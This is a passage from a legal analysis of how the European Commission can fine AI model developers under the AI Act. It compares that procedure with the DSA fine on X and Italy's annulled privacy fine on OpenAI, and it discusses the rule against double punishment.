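The Commission can appoint outside experts from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through a procurement procedure. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

Uuk compared this with the European Medicines Agency, which looks back three years, and the European Food Safety Authority, which looks back five. He also thought contracts were too narrow a test, because an expert may depend on a developer for research funding or computing power. But he recognised that few people can do this work and many of them have worked for a developer. He therefore proposed disregarding past ties until August 2028 and applying stricter rules afterwards, with a 12-month ban on joining a developer after an appointment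 ends.

The Commission added the declaration of interests but not the ban. An expert can therefore assess a developer's model and take a job with that developer a few months later, which would make even an honest favourable assessment look suspect.

CCIA Europe worried about the opposite kind of bias, since a member of the scientific panel could help raise the alarm about a model and then be appointed to evaluate it. The final text still permits this. It also lets one expert test the models of several competitors and doesn't expressly require experts to delete a developer's material when they finish.

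A developer can now submit "reasoned observations" about an expert. The Commission may remove the expert if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" a lack of independence or of the other qualities that Article 92 requires. This standard is demanding, and the clause containing it refers to the wrong paragraph. A developer with a good objection should still raise it early, since a court may later ask why it did not object at the time.

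### From the opening of a case to the reply

The Commission can open a fining case "in respect of relevant conduct" listed in Article 101. The regulation sets no threshold of suspicion.

If the Commission thinks it has a case, it sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases.

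The developer's reply to the findings can't exceed 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words in total, excluding annexes of evidence. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive the limit in complex technical cases, but the final text doesn't allow this. The limit looks workable for most disputes. The short deadline is the greater problem, because a developer may need to rerun safety tests before it can reply.

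The law also treats a digital document as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it, not the day the developer sends it. A developer that files on the last evening could therefore miss the deadline if the acknowledgement comes the next morning. The Commission must acknowledge replies "without delay", and a court would probably not let it benefit from its own slowness, but a careful lawyer would still file a few days early.

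### Seeing the evidence

The developer can't see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents they cite, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted. The developer must name these people in advance, and none of them may be its employees.

This system matters most if the Commission compares one developer with its rivals. Suppose the Commission argues that a firm's safety tests were inadequate because two competitors tested their models more thoroughly. The firm's outside expert can read the competitors' full test reports and look for flaws in the comparison, but can't show the reports to the firm's own engineers, who know its model best. The expert has one week to ask for a version the firm can see. The Commission will agree only exceptionally, if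 that version is indispensable to the firm's defence.

CCIA Europe, which represents companies whose secrets will be in the file, objected that the draft gave the Commission too much freedom to disclose source code and gave companies too little time to stop it. The final text still lets the Commission disclose material that a company has marked as confidential unless the company objects within one week. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision and disclose the material no sooner than a week later.

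The file may also reveal who complained. Uuk asked for an explicit rule protecting complainants' identities, because a developer could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access to its model. The final text has no such rule. A complainant can ask the Commission to treat its name as confidential, but this would normally hide the name from the developer and not from its outside lawyers, who could still read the complaint unless the Commission withheld it in "exceptional circumstances" under the regulation.

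Neither the developer nor its lawyers have a right to see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with the scientific panel and national authorities. But the Commission can disclose and use whatever it needs to prove the breach. The regulation doesn't specify whether an outside expert's evaluation report counts as internal. The Commission would have to disclose such a report if it relied on it in its findings.

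### No oral hearing and no hearing officer

The developer defends itself only on paper. BSA criticised this and asked for an oral hearing and an independent official to settle procedural disputes, as in competition cases. The Commission added neither. Competition law also gives companies more time, while the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives them less:

| | Model developers | Competition law | Digital Services Act |
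|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to reply | 21 days | Four weeks | 14 days |
| Right to an oral hearing | No | Yes, on request | No |
| Hearing officer | No | Yes | No |
| Source of the power to order interim measures | Implementing regulation | Council regulation | The Act itself |
| When the Commission can order them | Before proceedings open | Urgent cases, after hearing the company | During proceedings |

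In competition cases, a hearing officer who works separately from the team that built the case can rule on disputes about deadlines and access to the file. In a case against a model developer, the Commission rules on these disputes itself. If it wrongly refuses more time or withholds a document, the developer may have to wait for the final decision before a court can correct the mistake.

The lack of an oral hearing is unlikely to make a fine unlawful. The EU courts don't generally treat the right to be heard as a right to speak in person, and under *Menarini* a full court review can make up for weaknesses in the earlier procedure. BSA's practical argument is stronger. A dispute about whether a safeguard works can turn on technical details that engineers could quickly clarify in person, while an exchange of long documents may leave the two sides misunderstanding each other. The regulation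 doesn't forbid a voluntary meeting, so the Commission could offer one.

### Closing and reopening a case

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a formal decision. Before it does so, a downstream provider whose complaint started the case can give its views. CCIA Europe opposed this right and Uuk supported it, noting that such companies bear the consequences of a bad model but have little influence over its developer. Uuk also wanted civil society groups and independent researchers to be able to submit evidence, and the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation, but the final text provides for neither.

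The Commission can reopen the case if a developer breaks binding commitments, if the measures it took don't work, if the closure rested on misleading information or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The list is introduced by "including", so other reasons might also be enough. CCIA Europe wanted to limit reopening to cases with significant new evidence. If the Commission reopened a case without anything new, the developer could still object that it had relied on the formal decision to close it.

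### How long the Commission has

The Commission must impose a fine within five years of the breach, or of the end of a continuing breach. If a developer never publishes its training summary, the breach continues and the five years do not begin. Any investigative step restarts the five years, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue.

However often the clock restarts, the Commission has at most ten years, plus any time during which its decision is before the EU courts:

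latest date for a fine = end of the breach + 10 years + time in court

The dates below are invented:

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | The developer gives a misleading answer | The Commission has until March 2032 |
| March 2031 | The Commission requests documents | The limit moves to March 2036 |
| March 2035 | The Commission opens proceedings | Five more years would run to 2040, but the ten-year cap applies in March 2037 |
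| September 2036 | The Commission has imposed a fine, and the developer sues | The clock stops with six months left |
| September 2039 | The court annuls the fine over a procedural error | The Commission has until March 2040 to adopt a new one |

CCIA Europe wanted each step to pause the limitation period instead of restarting it, and wanted a closed list of the steps that would do so. The Commission kept its draft, which Uuk supported because it takes the same approach as competition law and the EU's other digital laws. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. That period also restarts with each attempt to collect, and it pauses while the developer has extra time to pay.

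Article 101 contains no time limit, so the Commission set one in the implementing regulation. Developers have little reason to challenge that limit, because striking it out would leave the Commission without a fixed deadline. They have a much better reason to sue over Article 5(3).

### Keeping a model off the market before a case opens

Under Article 5(3), the Commission may order interim measures "before opening proceedings". There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and the Commission must make a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning a finding that appears justified at first sight. The measures can include preventing the developer from making the model available on the market.

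Uuk considered this power indispensable because a dangerous model can affect many products and users before an investigation ends. He wanted the power to continue after the Commission opens a case, and he called the restriction to the earlier stage "arbitrary". The restriction is odd because the Commission would lose the power to issue a new order just when it decided that the case warranted formal proceedings.

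The more serious gaps concern what happens after an order. Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration and doesn't oblige the Commission to open a case afterwards. The developer would have no right to see the file until the Commission issues preliminary findings. By contrast, interim measures under competition law and the DSA must run for a specified, renewable period. Competition rules also give the company at least a week to respond before the Commission orders the measures.

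The DSA also makes it much harder to shut a service down. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that a platform can be banned, in essence, only if it refuses to remove illegal content, and only with a court's involvement. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that law. The Commission would therefore need a court to block ChatGPT under the DSA, but it could try to keep the underlying model off the market by its own decision under Article 5(3).

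CCIA Europe also complained that the developer has no right to be heard, which is only partly true. Article 94 of the Act gives the developer a right to comment before a measure is taken, and an implementing regulation can't remove it. But that right gives way in urgent cases, and every order under Article 5(3) is by definition urgent.

#### Can an implementing act create this power?

The EU treaties distinguish two kinds of rules that the Commission can make under a law. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers delegated acts, which may supplement or amend a law's non-essential elements and which Parliament and the Council can block. Article 291 covers implementing acts, which may only set out how to apply the law. In a 2014 dispute over an EU job-search network (C-65/13), the Court of Justice confirmed that an implementing act can't supplement the law, even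 on non-essential points.

Only the legislature can decide a law's essential elements. In a 2012 case about rules that let border guards stop and search ships at sea (C-355/10), the Court held that these elements include political choices and powers that interfere so heavily with fundamental rights that the legislature must be involved. An order that takes a company's main product off the market interferes with its freedom to conduct a business under the Charter, so a developer could argue that the legislature itself had to create the power to issue such an order.

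CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act provides for interim measures only for AI systems and that the Commission should delete Article 5(3). The Act's wording supports this argument. The regulation rests on Article 92(6), which concerns evaluations, and Article 101(6), which allows "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings. An interim order against a developer is hardly a safeguard for that developer, and an order issued before proceedings open isn't obviously an arrangement for those proceedings.

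The Commission's best reply is that Article 93 already gives it the power, by letting it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 5(2) of the regulation confirms that the Commission can use its Article 93 powers before opening a fining case. On this view, Article 5(3) merely describes how the Commission would use them in an emergency.

It could also cite *Camera Care* (792/79 R, 1980). The competition regulation of the time didn't mention interim measures, but the Court held that the power to end an infringement included a power to take urgent, temporary measures. One condition was that the Commission must respect the company's right to be heard.

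*Camera Care* is helpful but predates the treaty articles that now separate delegated from implementing acts. Since then, legislators have expressly provided for interim measures in competition law, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, which makes their omission for AI models look more deliberate. The Court also limited the precedent in *Ford* (228/82, 1984), where it annulled an interim measure because the Commission could not have ordered it in its final decision. A final decision under Article 101 imposes a fine, and only Article 93 can lead to a model's withdrawal.

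If Article 5(3) adds nothing to Article 93, it is valid but unnecessary. If it adds something, such as a power to act on weaker evidence, it goes beyond what an implementing act may do. The EU courts prefer to read an implementing rule consistently with the law above it where they can. They would therefore probably uphold Article 5(3) but require the Commission to show each time, as Article 93 requires, that the measure is "necessary and appropriate".

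#### What happens if the developer ignores the order

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93" or for breaching the "relevant provisions" of the Act. It doesn't mention interim orders under the procedural regulation, and Article 49 of the Charter makes it difficult to read either phrase broadly enough to cover them. The Commission therefore probably couldn't fine a developer for ignoring an order based on Article 5(3) alone.

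The Commission could still fine the developer for the underlying breach and treat the continued sale of the model as making that breach more serious, but it would have to prove the breach fully. It also couldn't impose daily penalties, because Article 101 contains no proper power to do so. Uuk asked the Commission to fill that gap in the implementing regulation, but a daily penalty created there would have had the same legal weakness as Article 5(3).

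The Commission's safest course is to base any urgent order expressly on Article 93 and explain why the order meets that article's conditions. A refusal to comply would then clearly fall within Article 101. An order might still achieve little against an open model, as CCIA Europe pointed out. The developer can take down its own copy but can't retrieve the copies others have downloaded.

### When the Commission uses the wrong type of act

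The General Court recently took a strict view of the boundary between the two types of act. Under the DSA, the largest platforms pay the Commission an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. The fee depends partly on each platform's average monthly users. Because platforms counted users differently, the Commission devised a common method for 2023, using data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. It attached the method to the implementing decisions that set each platform's fee.

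Meta (T-55/24) and TikTok (T-58/24) sued, and both won in the General Court on 10 September 2025. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the court accepted that the Commission could use a common method. But the DSA requires the Commission to set out the method for calculating fees in a delegated act, and counting users was an "essential and indispensable element" of that calculation. By using an implementing decision instead, the Commission had avoided consulting national experts and denied Parliament and the Council the chance to object.

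The Commission argued that the annex only explained its reasoning. The judges disagreed, because the document was long, detailed and meant for every platform. They also rejected the Commission's argument that a detailed delegated act would need updating every year. No provision allowed the Commission to supplement the fee rules through an implementing act, so the annex had no legal basis.

The platforms' victory changed little at first. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025), the General Court found no error in the duty to pay a fee. It therefore left the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly. A Commission spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that this was "a purely formal correction".

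The Commission nonetheless lodged an appeal in the Meta case (C-744/25 P) on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*, and MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reported in January that it was contesting both rulings. An appeal prevents a judgment from becoming final, so it postpones the start of the 12 months. In February 2026 Meta brought another case, this time over its 2025 fee, according to MLex's *Meta goes to EU court again to contest Digital Services Act*.

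A developer could use these rulings against Article 5(3), since in both situations the Commission included something in an implementing act that the law hadn't authorised it to include. The DSA was clearer, though, because it expressly required a delegated act for the fee method. If the Court of Justice reverses the rulings because the user count was a mere detail of applying the law, the developer's argument will be weaker, although a power to stop the sale of a model is much harder to describe as a detail.

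Losing would also have worse consequences for the Commission than it did in the fee cases. It could repair the fee decisions by adopting a delegated act, but the AI Act doesn't empower it to create interim measures that way either. Unless it could rely on Article 93, it would have to ask Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. The court would have less reason to leave an annulled order in effect, because a developer has no duty to keep its model off the market unless a valid order requires it. In the fee cases, Meta and TikTok owed a fee whichever act contained the method for calculating it.

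## The fine on X under the Digital Services Act: a Commission sanction in court and in politics

The nearest precedent for a fine on a model developer is the Commission's €120 million fine on X, Elon Musk's social media platform, on 5 December 2025. It was the Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Like the AI Act's model rules, the DSA is based on Article 114 and lets the Commission investigate a company, find a breach and set the penalty itself. Musk and the companies that own X are contesting the fine in the General Court, and the US government has asked to join the case on their side.

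### The breaches

The Commission opened proceedings on 18 December 2023 and adopted its preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. X replied that September, and the Commission took another 14 months to decide. It didn't publish the decision. The Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released it in January 2026, according to *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026).

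The *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025) sets a separate fine for each of three breaches. The examples in the table come from Fabbri's analysis.

| Breach | Example of what the Commission found | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive design | Anyone could buy the blue tick that had once shown that Twitter had checked an account holder's identity | €45 million |
| Inadequate archive of advertisements | Users couldn't search by an advertisement's content, and even an empty report took 3 minutes 20 seconds | €35 million |
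| Obstructing researchers | X had rejected 95.8% of applications for access to public data by May 2024 | €40 million |

Officials could easily check most of this by using the site, timing the searches and reading X's replies to researchers. In February 2026, the Commission was still investigating allegations that were harder to check, such as a failure to control illegal content.

### How the Commission set the amount

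The DSA caps a fine at 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. The Commission had no guidelines for fines under the law, so it borrowed its method from competition cases. It considered two of the breaches serious and the third, the deceptive blue tick, particularly serious because the tick harmed users directly. All three had lasted at least 27 months. The Commission found no aggravating circumstances and treated the law's novelty as a reason to lower the fines.

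The Commission didn't explain how these factors led to €45 million for the blue tick. That makes the amount hard to contest, because X can't show that a particular step in the calculation was wrong.

The released copy blacks out the turnover of X Holdings, one of X's parent companies. But the Commission states that the three fines together don't exceed 6% of it, which implies a minimum:

€120 million ÷ 0.06 = €2 billion

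The Commission also interpreted the ceiling as applying to each breach separately. With a turnover of exactly €2 billion, X Holdings would have faced a maximum of €120 million for each breach, or €360 million in total.

### Who has to pay

X's Irish subsidiary runs the platform in the EU. The Commission held the subsidiary liable together with X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk, and can demand the full €120 million from any of them.

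The DSA imposes its duties on the "provider" of a service but doesn't define the word. The Commission read it to mean the whole economic unit behind the service, including a controlling shareholder. It relied on competition law, which presumes that a parent company controls a subsidiary it fully owns. For Musk, it cited his own posts and evidence that he controlled the parent companies. In the posts, he had announced changes to the blue tick and suggested that he was behind the end of free data access.

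X objected that the legislators had deliberately written "provider" rather than "undertaking", the competition law term. The Commission answered that only the people who take the strategic decisions can make a service comply. It had a firmer argument on the maximum fine, because the DSA defines turnover by reference to the EU merger regulation, which counts the turnover of a whole group.

The Commission at first also treated SpaceX, Neuralink and The Boring Company, three other Musk companies, as part of the provider, but it didn't address the final decision to them. It didn't have to settle whether their revenue counted, because the fines were already below 6% of X Holdings' turnover.

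### The challenge in the General Court

Brandstätter and Crofts (2026), in *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*, report that the General Court registered three cases on 16 February 2026. Musk brought one, X.AI Holdings another, and the Irish subsidiary and X Holdings the third. The grounds of the X.AI Holdings case (T-120/26) appear in EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). The company makes eight pleas:

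- three dispute that it is liable for the conduct of X at all;
- one alleges breaches of its rights of defence;
- three argue that the Commission read the duties on design, advertising and research too broadly;
- one attacks the fine, partly for inadequate reasons and for ignoring the novelty of the alleged infringement.

#### Due process

X.AI Holdings has a strong complaint that the Commission fined it without first sending it any preliminary findings. The Commission addressed its preliminary findings of July 2024 to Musk, X Holdings and the Irish subsidiary, and X.AI Holdings became the parent company only in March 2025. In *ARBED* (C-176/99 P, 2003), a steel cartel case, the Court of Justice annulled a parent company's fine because the Commission had sent its written charges only to a subsidiary, even though the parent knew about them. X.AI Holdings also objects that the Commission fined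 it for a period before it existed.

Winning on these points might not reduce the total, because the other three would still owe the full €120 million unless they won too. Musk's position is weaker on this issue, because he received the preliminary findings but neither answered them nor asked to see the file.

The dispute over access to the file matters for AI developers because the AI Act's procedural regulation uses much the same system. The Commission gave X the documents it had cited in its findings. X's outside advisers could read the rest, about 3,800 documents, in a room on the Commission's premises for five working days. They had four laptops without internet access, two of which briefly crashed. X argued that most of the documents weren't confidential and that its own staff should have seen them. It also complained that the Commission had relied on interviews with third parties,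 which officials wrote up afterwards, instead of formal requests for information.

The Commission replied that the advisers had seen the whole file and had never asked for more time in the room. It had also twice extended the deadline for X's reply, from 25 days to 73. The extensions weaken X's complaint about time, but not its objection that the people who knew the platform best couldn't read most of the evidence. To win on that point, X will probably have to identify a document that its staff could have used to change the outcome.

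#### Bias and competence

X has publicly accused the Commission of bias, but none of the eight pleas in the X.AI Holdings case alleges bias as a separate ground. In a statement reproduced in ADF International's *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026), X described breaches of due process "suggesting prosecutorial bias". ADF International, a conservative legal group that supports the challenge, adds that the Commission acts as regulator, prosecutor and judge.

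The best evidence for the accusation is the conduct of Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the DSA until September 2024. When Twitter left a voluntary code on disinformation in 2023, he wrote, "You can run but you can't hide." In 2024 he publicly pressed Musk about the DSA shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. A judge who behaved like this would have to withdraw from the case. But Breton's remarks were about disinformation and harmful content, not the ticks, advertisements and data access for which X was fined. A different commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, signed the decision. The EU courts will want evidence that hostility towards Musk affected the findings.

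X.AI Holdings doesn't plead that Article 114 is an inadequate basis for Commission fines either. Its closest argument is that the legislators never authorised the Commission to extend liability across a corporate group. Its case is therefore unlikely to settle the main constitutional doubt about fines on AI developers, but it could settle how far up a corporate group such fines can reach.

### The US government's intervention

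On 24 September 2026 the United States applied to intervene in Musk's case and in the case brought by the Irish subsidiary and X Holdings. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice objects that the Commission reached American companies outside its jurisdiction and accuses it of disregarding the "corporate veil", the principle that shareholders don't normally answer for a company's conduct.

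The objection about jurisdiction is the weaker one, because X offers its service to tens of millions of people in the EU through a Dublin company, and foreign businesses that sell in a market normally have to follow its rules. The corporate veil argument, which overlaps with the pleas of X.AI Holdings, is more serious, particularly for Musk, whom the Commission fined as an individual.

By early December there were no reports of a ruling on the United States' application to intervene or on the fine itself. The United States must show that it has an interest in the result of the case, and an intervener may only support the outcome that one side seeks. If the court allows it to intervene, the United States could apply again when an American AI developer challenges a fine.

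The court case is part of a wider campaign. US officials have described the DSA as online censorship. Less than three weeks after the fine, the US State Department barred Breton and four European campaigners against disinformation and online hate from entering the country. France backed the Commission within three days of the fine. The French Foreign Ministry's *European commission fine against X* (2025) states that complying with the DSA is not optional.

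### Did politics affect the Commission's decisions?

The Commission denies any link between its digital cases and its trade talks with Washington. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said of the tariff negotiations, "From our perspective, nothing will change because of a DSA case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

Press reports from 2025 suggest otherwise, at least about timing. In July the Financial Times reported that the Commission had stalled its decision on X while it negotiated a trade deal with the United States. In early September Reuters reported that the Commission had held back a competition fine on Google after its trade commissioner objected. Within days the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, and Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation.

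These reports relied on unnamed officials, and part of the delay in the X case is explained by X's change of owners within Musk's group in March 2025, about which the Commission sent it new questions in June. But by then the Commission had already held X's reply to the preliminary findings for more than eight months. Most plausibly, trade concerns could postpone a decision but didn't stop the Commission from fining large American companies.

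It is harder to tell whether politics affected the size of the fines. X was the first company fined under the DSA, but its fine is not the largest. The Commission later fined two online marketplaces with Chinese roots, Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reported that the latter, announced on 20 July 2026, was the largest DSA fine up to then.

Three fines for different conduct are too few to show that the Commission is tougher on Chinese companies than on American ones. The Chinese marketplaces' breaches concerned the sale of illegal products, some of them unsafe, which the Commission could reasonably treat as worse than a misleading tick.

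Some DSA cases end without a fine. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA* announces Meta's promises to make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Settlements like this are useful, but they also let a politically cautious Commission close a case without a confrontation.

### Should a political body punish companies?

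The case against the Commission's role rests on a conflict of interest. The commissioners who vote on a fine also negotiate tariffs, promote European industry and depend on good relations with national governments. Companies can't know whether the commissioners fined one of them for its conduct or to make a political point, or whether they spared another to protect a trade deal. An independent agency would have fewer such motives, though EU law limits how much discretion it could have.

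Defenders of the Commission answer that it is accountable to the European Parliament and the EU courts. Parliament approves each new Commission and can dismiss it by a two-thirds majority, and the courts can annul a fine or change its amount. The treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. Regnier pointed to court review when he defended the X fine, saying it would be "for the court to decide as always".

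This is a good answer for a company the Commission has fined, because judges can annul a decision based on poor evidence, whatever the commissioners' motives. It is much weaker when the Commission delays or drops a case, because there is then no fine for a court to review. Parliament can ask questions and threaten to dismiss the commissioners, but it can't order them to fine anyone, and its pressure is also political.

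The greater danger for AI may therefore be too little enforcement. The developers of the most capable models are mostly American, so nearly every large fine would risk retaliation. The Commission could reduce suspicion by publishing its decisions promptly and by setting itself a deadline to decide once a company has replied to the preliminary findings. It did neither in the X case, and the public first read its full reasoning when a hostile committee in Washington released it.

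### What carries over to fines on AI developers

The X decision suggests how the Commission would handle several questions that Article 101 leaves open. The Commission would probably apply the ceiling separately to each breach, so three breaches could expose a developer to fines totalling up to 9% of its turnover. It would also probably try to hold parent companies liable.

A developer would have better arguments than X against group liability, because the AI Act's wording is less helpful to the Commission:

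| | Fine on X | Fine on a model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 6% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Meaning of "provider" | Not defined | A natural or legal person, or a public body |
| Meaning of "turnover" | Defined by reference to the whole undertaking | Not defined in Article 101 |
| Means of enforcing compliance afterwards | Daily penalties and an action plan | A request under Article 93, then a further fine |

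The last row could make a considerable difference in practice, because a model developer would not face either of the tools the Commission used on X and Temu. The Commission ordered X to fix the blue tick within 90 working days and warned of daily penalties if it didn't. After Temu's fine, the Commission accepted a plan of five measures from the company and gave it four months to produce an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

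The Commission's treatment of novelty should also apply to fines on AI developers. X argued that the DSA was vague, that no court had interpreted it and that the Commission had given no guidance. The Commission replied that companies must work out what a new law requires from the day it applies, but it still lowered the fine because this was the first decision. The first AI developer to face a fine can ask for the same reduction.

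An AI developer's argument about vagueness would often be stronger than X's. According to Fabbri, outside researchers could in principle reproduce most of the Commission's findings against X, whereas a dispute about an AI model's systemic risk would depend on expert tests and an unsettled standard. The Commission hadn't yet fined X under the most similar part of the DSA, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks.

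## Italy's fine on OpenAI: several authorities and the rule against double punishment

The Commission's exclusive powers over model developers cover only the AI Act. Privacy, consumer and competition authorities can still punish the same companies under the laws they enforce, sometimes for the same conduct. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in late 2024, partly for how the company had trained its models. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 because the case belonged to the Irish authority, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

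### The Garante's findings

The fining decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), traces the case to press reports of a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. Ten days later the Garante banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April, after OpenAI offered to cooperate, but ordered changes to the service. Within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

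The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the five breaches for which the Garante later fined the company:

- It didn't notify the Garante of the data breach caused by the bug.
- It couldn't show that it had identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data before it started.
- Its privacy information was inadequate.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It didn't run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

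The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. It took OpenAI's cooperation into account when setting the fine, according to Garante Privacy's *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation* (2024).

The training charge overlaps most with the AI Act. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest, while the AI Act requires a developer to document its training data and publish a summary of it. A developer that doesn't know whose data it has collected will struggle to comply with either law.

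### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company active in several EU countries deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so every national authority could act. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante formally charged the company. The Garante sent Ireland its file on the continuing breaches and kept the cases on those it considered finished.

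The Tribunale di Roma held that the Garante should have handed over the whole case. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities agree on common interpretations of the GDPR. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The opinion is "mainly" about continuing breaches, but the court didn't read that word as excluding breaches that had ended. It also objected that the Garante's approach would require a judge to decide when each breach ended before knowing which authority was competent.

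The ruling gives companies and regulators a clear test, but it lets a company change its regulator mid-case by opening an office. It relies mainly on an opinion that the court described as soft law. The court upheld the first of OpenAI's ten grounds and didn't rule on the others. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, drew attention to this gap. By early December 2026 there were no reports of an appeal by the Garante.

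A similar problem could arise under the AI Act. Suppose a national authority is investigating a company's chatbot, built on a licensed model, when the model's developer buys the company. The developer and the company now belong to the same undertaking, so Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over the chatbot. The article has no rule for pending cases. On the Rome court's reasoning, the national authority would have to hand over its case, and a fine it imposed after the purchase could be annulled.

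### Other laws that still apply

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, with narrow exceptions. Privacy authorities can sometimes change a developer's conduct without a fine. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that X agreed to stop permanently.

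Moving supervision to Dublin doesn't end the Garante's role either. In November 2026 it fined Meta €805 million over a Facebook feature that suggested users post photos and videos from their phone galleries, according to Sky TG24's *Garante* (2026). Meta's EU headquarters is in Ireland, but the Garante acted under separate rules on the privacy of electronic communications, which the one-stop shop doesn't cover. Panetta describes these rules as "enforceable in their own right" in *The Garante's recent 805M euro sanction on the ePrivacy Directive*. The Garante could apply the same rules to a developer that reads data from users' devices.

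### When a second punishment is lawful

Article 50 of the Charter protects a person from being tried or punished twice for the same offence. A developer can rely on it only if:

- both penalties are criminal in nature, as large regulatory fines almost certainly are;
- both cases concern the same person;
- the first case ended in a final decision on the merits, whether a conviction or an acquittal;
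- both cases concern the same facts, even if the two laws describe the offence differently.

Under the third condition, the Rome judgment wouldn't stop the Irish authority from fining OpenAI over the launch of ChatGPT, because the Rome court never ruled on the merits. In *Limburgse Vinyl Maatschappij* (C-238/99 P, 2002), a plastics cartel case, the Court of Justice let the Commission punish companies again after its first decision had failed on procedural grounds.

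The second condition may cause disputes because the two laws can apply to different companies in a group. For example, a privacy authority might fine OpenAI's Irish subsidiary while the Commission fined its American parent. The Commission could argue that these are different persons, but that would be hard to reconcile with arguing that the whole group is a single undertaking when it calculates the maximum fine.

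Even when all four conditions are met, the protection isn't absolute. *bpost* (C-117/20, 2022) concerned discounts offered by Belgium's postal operator. The postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million for discriminating between customers, but a Brussels court annulled the fine because the discounts weren't discriminatory. Before the annulment, the competition authority had fined bpost about €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position, after taking the first fine into account. bpost argued that it couldn't be punished for conduct it had been cleared of.

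The Court of Justice held that a second case about the same facts can be lawful because the Charter allows limits on rights if they are necessary and proportionate. It set these conditions:

- **Complementary aims.** The two laws must address different aspects of the conduct. The postal rules were meant to open up the postal market, and competition law was meant to protect competition within it.
- **Clear rules.** The company must be able to foresee that its conduct could lead to two cases, and that the authorities will coordinate.
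- **Coordination.** The authorities must actually work together and bring their cases close together in time.
- **A proportionate total.** The penalties together must match the seriousness of the conduct, so the second authority has to consider the first penalty.

The Court decided *Nordzucker* (C-151/20) on the same day. Germany's competition authority had fined the sugar producer Südzucker €195.5 million for a cartel, and its decision mentioned a telephone call about the Austrian market. Austria's authority then brought its own case over that call. The Court held that Austria could proceed only if the German decision hadn't already punished the cartel's effects in Austria. Otherwise, two authorities would be applying the same ban for the same purpose, and the second case could not be justified.

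The order in which penalties become final also matters. In 2016 Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million over its emissions cheating. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion two years later, but that penalty became final first because Volkswagen accepted it. In *Volkswagen Group Italia* (C-27/22, 2023), the Court held that the German penalty could block the Italian one, even though the Italian authority had acted first. It also saw no sign that the two authorities had coordinated. An AI developer could likewise accept one fine quickly and try to use it to challenge another that was still on appeal.

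### The duty to consult

Authorities can also reach conflicting conclusions about the same practice. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from combining users' data from different sources without proper consent. It treated Facebook's breach of the GDPR as part of an abuse of its dominant position, although other authorities are responsible for enforcing the GDPR.

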